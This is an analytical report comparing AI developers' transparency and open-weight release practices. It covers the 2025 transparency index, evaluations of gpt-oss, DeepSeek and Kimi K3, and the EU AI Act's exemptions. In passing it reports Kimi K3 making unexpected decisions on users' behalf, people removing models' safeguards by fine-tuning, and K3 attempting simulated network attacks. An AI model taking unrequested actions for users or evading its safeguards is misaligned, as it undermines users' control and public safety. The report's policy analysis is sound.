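The open-weight group's averages depend heavily on IBM, which earned all 26 points for data and compute and 16 of the 17 for safety. The other four earned 30% of the points for data and compute, twice the closed developers' share, but only 24% of the points for safety. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which Wan and colleagues call arguably the most salient open developers of 2025, got five of a possible 51 safety points between them. OpenAI got 12 out of 17, and Anthropic got 11.

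In the safety comparison, open-weight developers scored higher than closed developers on the risk indicators, with 40% of the points to 28%, though here too the lead disappears without IBM. They scored lower on safeguards, with 32% to 40%. But one of the five safeguard indicators covers how the company prevents people from stealing or leaking the weights, which makes little sense for a model that anyone can download, although IBM and AI21 Labs still earned the point. Without that indicator, the groups are almost equal on safeguards, at 30% for open-weight developers and 31% for closed ones.

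A company's score seems to depend more on who its customers are than on whether it releases weights. IBM and AI21 Labs, the two open-weight developers with high scores, sell mainly to other businesses. So does Writer, the only closed developer with a high score. Amazon is an exception, since it also counts as business-focused but scored only 39. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for the information, because a company that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. Among the nine companies with a consumer business, the three open-weight ones averaged 30 and the six closed ones 28. On safety, the open-weight ones averaged fewer than two points out of 17, against five and a half for the closed ones.

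### The correlation that the California report cited

The California report's remark that open-weight developers tend to disclose more is based on the 2024 edition of the index. Bommasani and colleagues cite that edition as showing that this is especially true of how companies build their models. In 2025, open-weight developers still scored higher on average, but the median open-weight developer now scored lower than the median closed one. Open-weight developers still disclosed more about how they build their models, by both mean and median. The California report did not claim that they disclose more about safety, and the 2025 figures would not support that claim.

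The overall correlation had been weakening since the index began. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that all three open-weight developers in the first edition, in 2023, finished in the top four. In 2024, six of the 14 companies were open-weight developers, and the gap between open and closed developers narrowed. The group behind the StarCoder model came first with 85, while Adept, which had also released its weights, came last with 33.

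Among companies that switched between open and closed weights from 2024 to 2025, scores did not change in a consistent pattern. Mistral's flagship model went from open-weight to closed, and its score fell from 55 to 18. IBM switched from closed to open and rose from 64 to 95, but AI21 Labs made the same switch and fell from 75 to 66. Writer gained 16 points without releasing its weights. With so few companies and such different questions from one year to the next, these changes can't show that releasing weights makes a developer more transparent in general.

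### DeepSeek and OpenAI

DeepSeek and OpenAI have almost the same total, 32 and 35, but they got there in nearly opposite ways.

| Indicators | DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | OpenAI o3 (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Information about the model | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Risks | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Safeguards | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Monitoring after release | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| All 100 indicators | 32 | 35 |

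DeepSeek described its model's architecture in detail and disclosed how long the final training run took, what hardware it used, and how the company divided its computing power among its teams. OpenAI disclosed none of this. But OpenAI tested o3 for risks, published the results when it released the model, and named the outside parties it had hired to evaluate it. Unlike DeepSeek, it also reported how well its safeguards worked.

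OpenAI and DeepSeek got the same result on 53 indicators, with both earning the point on 10 and neither earning it on 43. OpenAI alone earned it on 25 and DeepSeek alone on 22. The two companies would probably have matched about as often if their points had been assigned at random. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from a total in the thirties about which of the two demands a company has met. An engineer who wants to learn how a reasoning model works will get more from DeepSeek, while an official worried about biological weapons will get more from OpenAI.

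### What the scores leave out

The researchers give companies points for disclosing information, not for being safe, and they do not rerun the companies' tests. If Alder, the invented company from earlier, published its two virology scores, it would earn the point for reporting how well its safeguards work, even if the questions had been too easy. The researchers try to discourage empty answers, and no company got the point for disclosing how far its training data overlaps with its test questions. That disclosure matters because overlap can go undetected, as Ai2's copies of ZebraLogic did.

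The risk indicators also treat all risks alike. IBM earned all five, and its report gives a separate result for each of seven harms, including explicit content, discrimination, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. One of the seven is "harmful information", but none is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control. This may be reasonable for Granite, which is a small model. Still, IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that it has told safety advocates what they most want to know, and a frontier developer could earn the same points without mentioning catastrophic risks.

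A high score partly reflects effort. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples that the researchers supplied, and companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not. Some of the information the researchers ask for, such as an organisation chart, is hard to find unless the company volunteers it. This could have put DeepSeek and Alibaba at a disadvantage, though a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra search for them. Anthropic did not write a report either, and it still came fourth. (Stanford's AI institute, which houses the index, has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues declare this and say that it did not affect the scores.)

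Other reviewers try to judge safety itself. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company scored above a C+ in the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI are near the top of the transparency index for safety disclosure, so disclosing a lot about some safeguards evidently did not stop them from weakening others.

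### The worry about disclosing security

Companies sometimes say that they can't describe their security because this would help attackers. Wan and colleagues accept that the trade-offs are real, but argue that a company can give enough detail to earn the point for preventing theft of its weights with little or no loss of security. They point out that eight of the 13 companies earned it. These included Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The index seems to have helped bring this about. Jennifer Wang and colleagues had earlier found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House had published nothing about how they protected their weights.

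This reply is partly convincing, because the companies with the most valuable weights apparently agree with it. But the index requires only a fairly general description. Bommasani and colleagues name more specific measures, such as detecting employees who might steal weights, and say it is unclear whether leading developers use them. An outsider would need that sort of detail to judge how secure a company is, but it would also help someone trying to steal the weights.

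Google makes a different security argument about compute. It will not disclose how many FLOP it used to train Gemini 2.5 because it thinks competitors or bad actors could combine that number with the number of weights and a summary of the training data to work out its methods. Google seems to have a point, at least about competitors, since anyone who knows two of the three quantities in the rule of thumb for compute (compute, weights and tokens) can estimate the third. But Google is mainly concerned about its trade secrets, and IBM and Writer published their compute figures.

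### Whether there is a 2026 edition

No fourth edition seems to have appeared by October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented the third as the latest. In April, Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) had reported the same fall from 58 to 40 points, but in an article on Stanford's AI Index, a separate annual survey of the whole field. The most recent scores therefore describe models that the leading companies have since replaced. Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more disclosure of training data, because the EU now requires developers to publish a summary of that data.

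## Open-weight releases with and without published safety evaluations

The index covered models from the first half of 2025, so it just missed gpt-oss, which OpenAI released that August. OpenAI, whose main models are closed, published the weights along with the results of tests meant to show how much harm other people could do with them. That release went further than most towards meeting both demands. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a far more capable open-weight model. Its model card gives results on 45 benchmarks, all of which measure what the model can do.

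A developer can publish both a model's weights and its safety test results. Open-source and safety advocates disagree mostly about timing. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking permission, but by then the developer can no longer take it back. Safety advocates therefore want to see test results before the weights are released.

### gpt-oss and the worst case

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss to do more safety testing. It did not publish the training data, so gpt-oss is an open-weight model but does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

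The developer of a closed model can test the system that customers will actually use, with its filters and monitoring in place. This would have told OpenAI little about gpt-oss, because anyone who downloaded the model could run it without a filter and train it further. OpenAI's staff therefore did what they feared an attacker might do. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they fine-tuned the model under controlled conditions to perform malicious tasks. They concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. The research covered biological and cyber misuse, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain. (Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, wrote this framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models of its own.)

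Because the weights are public, other researchers can attempt the same exercise, which they can't do with a closed model. If an outside team made gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI's staff did, OpenAI's estimate would be too low. A failed attempt would be only weak evidence that the estimate was right, because the team might have had less computing power or skill.

Özcan and her co-authors at the Centre for Future Generations find OpenAI's approach sensible but insufficient. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with whatever was available at the time, a baseline that keeps changing, and judged the result by its own framework. They also say nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. This is a little harsh, since OpenAI had outside experts review its method, but OpenAI set the standard itself and nobody else could have stopped the release.

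They also point out that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have since appeared. OpenAI's staff had assumed that people would remove the safeguards, and their conclusion was about how dangerous the model would be afterwards, so these versions alone do not show that OpenAI was wrong.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025

Özcan and colleagues write that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability "without presenting comparable evaluations". Both companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders had to trust them. The transparency index somewhat supports this complaint, since both companies scored badly on its safety indicators.

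DeepSeek has, however, discussed the risks of its reasoning model R1 in a peer-reviewed paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The paper acknowledges that people can trick R1 into answering harmful requests, that better reasoning makes such answers easier to act on, and that fine-tuning can further weaken the model's protections. Tse and colleagues cite this peer review as an example of good practice. But DeepSeek had published the weights in January, eight months earlier, so a reviewer who thought the release unwise could no longer have prevented it.

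Outsiders also test for things a developer might prefer not to mention. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how often Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, roughly as many as a May 2025 version of R1, and with 7% in English. A safety report about biological weapons and hacking would not normally include such a figure, and a company based in China has good reason not to publish one.

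### What Moonshot published about Kimi K3

Moonshot made K3 available as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post, describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion weights and says it still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The post contains no safety evaluation, but it lists some limitations, including "excessive proactiveness". Because Moonshot trained K3 with a particular emphasis on long, difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets a minor problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot advises users who need firm boundaries to state them in the model's instructions. This disclosure is useful, but safety advocates would also want to know how often the problem occurs and how far the model has gone.

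Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card comes closest to discussing safety in a footnote about an in-house programming test. Some of the test's 80 tasks concern cybersecurity and safety, so Moonshot reports how often three American models refused a task or passed it to another model, but it gives no figure for K3. The count was 14 for Claude Fable 5, ten for GPT-5.6 Sol and three for GPT-5.5.

Moonshot may have disclosed more elsewhere. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's independent notes on Moonshot's technical report and the rest of the release, lists a "cyber-capability evaluation" among the results but doesn't make clear whether Moonshot or someone else carried it out.

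Moonshot didn't fully satisfy open-source advocates either. It released six engineering projects under standard open-source licences, including software for running the model efficiently. But NVIDIA's catalogue entry for K3 lists the training data's size, collection method and labelling method as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate K3's training compute, which partly determines whether California's SB 53 covers Moonshot.

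Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone modify and redistribute the model. A company that sells access to AI models and has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months must first make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". These conditions protect Moonshot's business and its credit for the model. The only condition related to harmful use requires users to obey the law.

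### What outside evaluators found

On 23 July, before the weights came out, the British and American governments published the kind of test result that was missing from Moonshot's launch post. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main experiments. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

The evaluators first asked K3 to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at such tasks. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

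The evaluators then put K3 inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and told it to attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten. The network had nobody defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the evaluators conclude only that K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems once somebody has given it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

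The evaluators did all this without the weights, which shows that outside testing requires access but not necessarily open release. But their access was limited. Because of how K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests and estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. Moonshot was also free to ignore the results. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released the weights afterwards.

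*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, gives an idea of how quickly open-weight models are following closed ones. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the long hacking tasks in CyScenarioBench. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and the open-weight K3 has since done so too. Irregular still sees a clear advantage for the strongest closed models, which are better at completing long operations.

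Once the weights were out, people without government connections could test them too. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compares K3 as Moonshot hosts it, with the company's filter active, with the released weights running on another company's computers without that filter. The tests covered honesty, resistance to manipulation and knowledge of dangerous subjects, among other things. This comparison requires the released weights because users can't switch off the filter on Moonshot's own service. However, Agarwal also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning in the second version, so differences between the two could come from either change.

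### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July, the day after the government assessment, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the open letter mentioned earlier. Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) describes it as an appeal to policymakers to promote open-weight models so that America can keep its technological lead. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, and Microsoft, which hosts the letter, has stopped adding names.

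News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI signed, but Microsoft's list includes it, along with Google, Meta and Amazon. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) calls OpenAI "a later signer", which probably explains the confusion. EleutherAI and Nathan Lambert's Interconnects also signed, but Anthropic did not.

The letter's signatories claim that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They give three main reasons. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas many people can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it. Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. And if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that this is a real risk, but argue that prohibiting open weights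 is the wrong response.

They ask the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask it to protect distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. They do not ask developers to publish safety tests, before or after releasing weights. A shared evaluation framework would make such tests easier to run, but developers could still keep the results private.

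The letter also favours "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is reasonable for products that a company can recall, but by the time someone demonstrates a harm from an open-weight model, other people have already downloaded it.

### Finding a flaw after release

A few days before the letter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) made the case against releasing K3's weights in *Import AI 465*. Most thinking about AI safety assumes that a small number of companies run the powerful models and can block dangerous requests and check who their customers are. Clark wrote that releasing K3 would "completely change this", although he also expected a vast range of good effects. Both sides have a commercial interest in the question, since Clark's company sells access to closed models and many of the letter's signatories sell the chips and cloud computing on which people run open ones.

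The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, where having more people look for faults has often improved security. The comparison is weakest once someone finds a fault. When a program's maintainers publish a correction, most users want to install it. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that it helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. An honest company has a reason to switch, while a criminal who benefits from the fault will keep the old version.

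The model's size partly determines how many people could exploit such a flaw. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more specialised chips, which is more than most individuals have access to. Tse and colleagues therefore think the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-funded groups. But they warn against considering these groups in isolation, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which people with much less skill can then use. Those people would still need the hardware, or someone willing to host the model for them.

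Tse and colleagues point out that prompting an unmodified model shows only the minimum an attacker could get out of it. They therefore want developers to test for the worst case before release, roughly as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to give auditors full access to the weights so that they can do the same.

They also recommend precautions that still work after release. Most methods of making a trained model refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge fail once somebody fine-tunes it. Removing dangerous material from the data before training seems to last much longer, since fine-tuning cannot bring back knowledge that the model never had. If Alder, the invented company, had left virology papers out of Heron's training data, Heron might not have given 60 useful answers. Someone could still supply the missing papers later, for example by connecting Heron to a search engine. Stella Biderman,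 who supported the Open Source Initiative's definition, is among the researchers who have studied filtering training data in this way.

On training data, the demands of open-source advocates and safety advocates support each other. Outsiders can directly check a developer's claim to have filtered its training data only if the developer publishes the data, as Ai2 does. Moonshot's model card for K3 doesn't describe the training data or mention filtering it.

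### Judging a release against what already exists

Supporters of open weights say a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. They object that critics often judge a new model as if it were the only source of danger. If an open model offers only what is already easy to get, they argue, withholding it makes nobody much safer and deprives people of its benefits. OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss was a judgement about marginal risk.

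The argument is sound, and it shows why a raw test score means little. Suppose that Heron, with its refusals removed, gives useful answers to 60 of Alder's 200 virology questions. Heron adds little if a model that anyone can already download answers 55 of them, but a great deal if the best available model answers only five. Readers can't tell which is true from a system card that gives only the figure of 60.

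How much K3's release added depends on which model it is compared with. K3 is weak at hacking compared with the best closed models, but UK AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models with system-level safeguards off to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, and their developers can cut off a customer who misuses them. GLM-5.2 is the better comparison for someone who wants a model that no company can monitor. K3 completed six more steps of the simulated attack on average than GLM-5.2, so its release did add some capability.

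Measuring each release only against the one before also misses how small increases add up. From GLM-5.2 to K3, the average rose from step 11 to step 17. Two more improvements of the same size would take an open-weight model to step 29, slightly beyond the best closed models in the assessment. Developers could reach that level without any release looking reckless beside the previous one, though this is not a forecast. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically as well as each model's marginal risk.

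They still use marginal risk to decide how much testing to demand. A model that exceeds the best closed ones should face the most intensive evaluation, including a third-party audit. A model at the same level should get standard evaluations, and one well below it needs only a simplified version. A model can fall into more than one of these groups, as K3 did. It was well below the frontier at hacking, but by Moonshot's figures it came close to Claude Fable 5 on many programming and office tasks and beat it on some.

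### Releasing models in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in place of each developer's private judgement. Evaluators would assess the risk of releasing weights at a given level of capability, under current conditions, and decide which safeguards would make the release acceptable. More advanced models would face stricter conditions. In future, some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases are today. Özcan and colleagues expect the system to develop from voluntary standards towards binding law.

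Tse and colleagues turn a similar idea into three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards | Releases the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Releases in stages, or gives access only to vetted researchers or approved users |
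| Red | The model crosses a "red line", such as one for biological or cyber attacks | Suspends or postpones the release |

Tse and colleagues think a model should leave the green zone at a lower level of capability if its developer plans to release the weights, because the developer won't be able to monitor users or block requests afterwards. The exact boundary depends on how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what they could gain, and how well society could cope with the damage. For instance, a model might be acceptable only if the companies that make DNA to order screened every request. Tse and colleagues offer no formula for combining these factors, so two developers could apply the framework honestly to the same model and put it in different zones.

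The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which was released after K3. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely, including through its online service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is close to the order that safety advocates want, and the public still got the weights. But the framework, which Z.AI helped to write, relies on Z.AI's own statement for this account and doesn't give the evaluation results.

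A staged release only delays open access, whereas permanently restricting weights to approved users would rule it out, because the Open Source Initiative's definition requires that anyone be able to use a system for any purpose. Safety advocates may also object to such a restriction, because the weights become more likely to leak as more people hold approved copies, and a leak, like a release, cannot be reversed.

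Tse and colleagues also don't examine loss of control in detail, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. They may be right, but K3's tendency to make unexpected decisions for its users suggests why some safety advocates would want developers to test for loss of control anyway. If a closed model has this tendency, its developer can retrain it and switch off the old version.

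Unlike the signatories of the July letter, Tse and colleagues ask for safety disclosure. They want developers to publish a detailed model card, a technical report and evaluation data alongside the weights. If a model uses a long internal chain of reasoning before it answers, they want the card to say so and to explain whether anyone monitors the whole chain or only the final answer, and what risk remains. Moonshot's card for K3 states that the model always reasons this way, but gives no information about monitoring or the remaining risk.

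## The EU AI Act: publishing a model as a ground for exemption

In the European Union, a developer that publishes a model's weights may have less paperwork than one that keeps them secret. The AI Act treats an open release as a kind of transparency and, in return, waives two of its four main duties on developers of general-purpose models. The waiver does not cover the most capable models. Their developers must assess risks and report incidents whether or not they release the weights, but they report mostly to a regulator rather than the public.

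### The four duties

These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. In July 2025 it published guidelines on how it interprets them (European Commission, 2025). Under the guidelines' rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The rules apply wherever the developer is located, and they cover a free download if it is part of a commercial activity.

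The text of the law, which the European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces with later amendments, requires four things:

- Technical documentation. The developer records how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hands this over if the AI Office or a national authority asks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the file also covers the model's architecture, its data, and the computing power and energy used.
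- Information for downstream developers. Companies that build products on the model must receive enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The developer has to provide this without waiting for a request.
- A copyright policy. The developer must follow EU copyright law, including when rights holders have reserved their works from data mining.
- A public summary of the training content, written to a template from the AI Office.

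The developer of an openly licensed model does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream developers. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data because, the Commission says, an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data used for training".

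The training summary is more specific than anything California's AB 2013 clearly requires. Developers who collect data online must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But under the Act's preamble, which the European Commission quotes in its notice on the template, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", partly to protect trade secrets. The summary's main purpose is to help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work.

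### What the Commission accepts as open

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, information on its architecture and information on how to use it, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer can't charge for any of this.

According to the Commission, a developer loses the exemption if, for example, its licence limits the model to research or non-commercial use, requires a further licence once a product has a certain number of users, or makes some commercial users sign a separate agreement. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to AI models, so K3 would apparently not qualify however little computing power it had taken to train. The Commission also refuses the exemption if people can reach the model only on the developer's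 own website and have to pay or look at advertisements there. A developer can sell optional support without losing the exemption.

The Act requires much less than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Developers don't have to release their training code or describe their data in enough detail for someone to rebuild the system. The Commission also lets a licence forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. The Initiative's definition doesn't allow such a restriction. Safety advocates may welcome the restriction, though a licence is unlikely to deter a criminal who has a copy of the weights.

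### Where the exemption ends

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so they could do widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

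The Commission states that an open licence is not sufficient for exemption at this point, but says little about why. The reason is presumably that the exemption exists to encourage research and reward transparency, neither of which makes a dangerous model less dangerous. Publishing the weights lets outsiders learn more about such a model, but it also lets them use it.

Developers estimate their own training compute. They can use the rule of thumb from earlier (six times weights times tokens) or work from the hardware:

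*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the number of seconds they ran, *H* the most operations a chip can perform per second, and *U* the share of that maximum the chips achieved. Ai2 used 1,024 H100 chips for about 56 days to produce its first 32-billion-weight reasoning model. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. Even if Ai2's chips had run at full capacity the whole time, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold.

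The computing a developer must count includes fine-tuning and the generation of training data that isn't public, but not the training of a parent model used in distillation. A small model distilled from a very capable one could therefore come close to its parent's abilities with a fraction of the counted computing. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but only after someone noticed it.

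### Two models from Alder

Suppose Heron, the model from the invented company Alder, has 8 billion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its training took 6 × 8 billion × 10 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is enough for Heron to count as a general-purpose model, but only about a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold. Alder publishes the weights, the architecture and a user guide free of charge, under a licence that lets anyone do anything with them.

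Alder must have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. It doesn't have to prepare technical documentation, where the results of its virology test would go. Alder has to mention Heron's limitations in the user guide, but it could write that Heron sometimes declines questions about dangerous viruses and leave out that an early version answered 60 of them usefully. The Commission could designate Heron if its capabilities or impact rivalled those of the most advanced models, but it would have trouble judging this without knowing about the test.

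Alder then plans a successor with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which requires 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It must estimate this figure before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. The exemption no longer applies, even if Alder uses the same licence, so Alder has to prepare all the documentation and meet the extra duties for systemic risk.

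Alder may argue that the new model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission might agree, since that standard rises as models improve, but Alder has to comply in the meantime. Alder can't keep the model out of the systemic-risk category by training it to refuse dangerous questions. The Commission doesn't accept such precautions as a reason to exclude a model, though they do count towards Alder's duty to reduce the risk. This rule suits open-weight models, because anyone can undo that training.

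The guidelines are less helpful about people who remove a model's refusals. Someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alder's model. Fine-tuning that model on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the original compute, so whoever did it would normally have no duties under these rules. The Commission says that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above that threshold change a model's risk, which suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, Alder ought to test worst-case fine-tuning before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

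### The Code of Practice's safety chapter

The Act states the duties for systemic-risk models in general terms. For a practical way to meet them, developers can turn to a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drew up and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is meant only for developers of systemic-risk models, and following it is a way to show that they meet these duties:

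- They evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including organised attempts to make it misbehave, and document the results.
- They assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, which begins with the main training run and continues after release.
- They keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
- They protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

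The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A serious incident can be a major security breach, such as someone stealing the weights or the model copying itself out of the company. Some of this is hard to apply to open-weight models. Alder can guard its successor's weights until it publishes them, but after that it can't monitor most of the people using them.

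OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta, then among the best-known open-weight developers, had refused. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means how it meets them, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code. The Commission warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

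### Telling the regulator and telling everyone

Safety advocates would recognise most of this as what they have been asking for. But the Act does not itself require developers to publish their evaluations, risk assessments or incident reports. These go to the AI Office. Developers submit documents such as systemic-risk notifications through a platform that the European Commission says keeps them confidential. The Commission must also protect any trade secrets it receives.

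| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Everyone |
| Weights, architecture and user information, if the developer claims the exemption | Everyone |
| Capabilities, limitations and integration requirements | Companies that build on the model |
| Technical documentation, including evaluation results | The AI Office or national authorities, on request |
| Notification that a model crosses the threshold | The Commission |
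| Serious incidents involving systemic-risk models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU therefore requires companies to publish a small part of the information open-source advocates want, while most of what safety advocates want is available only to the company and the regulator.

Besides keeping dangerous details out of the wrong hands, reporting to a regulator lets the regulator insist on an answer. METR had to accept whatever the companies chose to redact from its questionnaire, whereas the AI Office can examine a model itself and a company that misleads it risks a large fine. A regulator may also learn of incidents sooner than the public. CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* quotes an official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' hacking incidents in 2026 before the public knew.

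The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the AI Office to understand what it reads. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, admits that advanced models are becoming harder to assess and that assessing them takes time and great expertise. If Alder's virology questions were too easy, a specialist at the AI Office might notice. An academic virologist might be more likely to notice, but she wouldn't see the questions unless Alder published them or the AI Office called her in. Bommasani and colleagues had this sort of outsider in mind when they argued for more public disclosure in California.

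### Whether weights can replace documents

The Act's preamble justifies the exemption by saying that models released with their weights, architecture and usage information "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness". This is partly true, because a company that wants to build on the model can read the public usage information and run its own tests. Under the exemption, downstream developers get a public document instead of a private one, with much of the same information.

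The technical documentation covers the developer's tests, data and computing, which the weights do not reveal. Ai2 publishes nearly all of this with Olmo 3, but a developer that releases only the weights and a user guide gets the same exemption. The Commission keeps the training summary compulsory because an open release may reveal little about the data. The same reasoning applies to evaluation results, but the Commission doesn't explain why developers are exempt from documenting them.

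The exemption may also reward companies for calling a restricted model open. The Commission's list of disqualifying licence terms addresses much of this problem. But its guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also don't describe any requirement for developers to apply for the exemption, so a company with a doubtful licence can decide for itself that it qualifies. The AI Office may find out only if it asks, or if a company building on the model complains.

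Defenders of the exemption reply that the paperwork would deter small and non-commercial projects. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the technical documentation must include the model's training and testing process, intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, methods of distribution, and input and output formats. The developer has to keep it up to date for as long as the model is in use. A university group that gives its model away has no revenue to pay for this, and might decide not to publish the weights at all. Researchers would then lose a model they could study because of documentation that the AI Office might never request.

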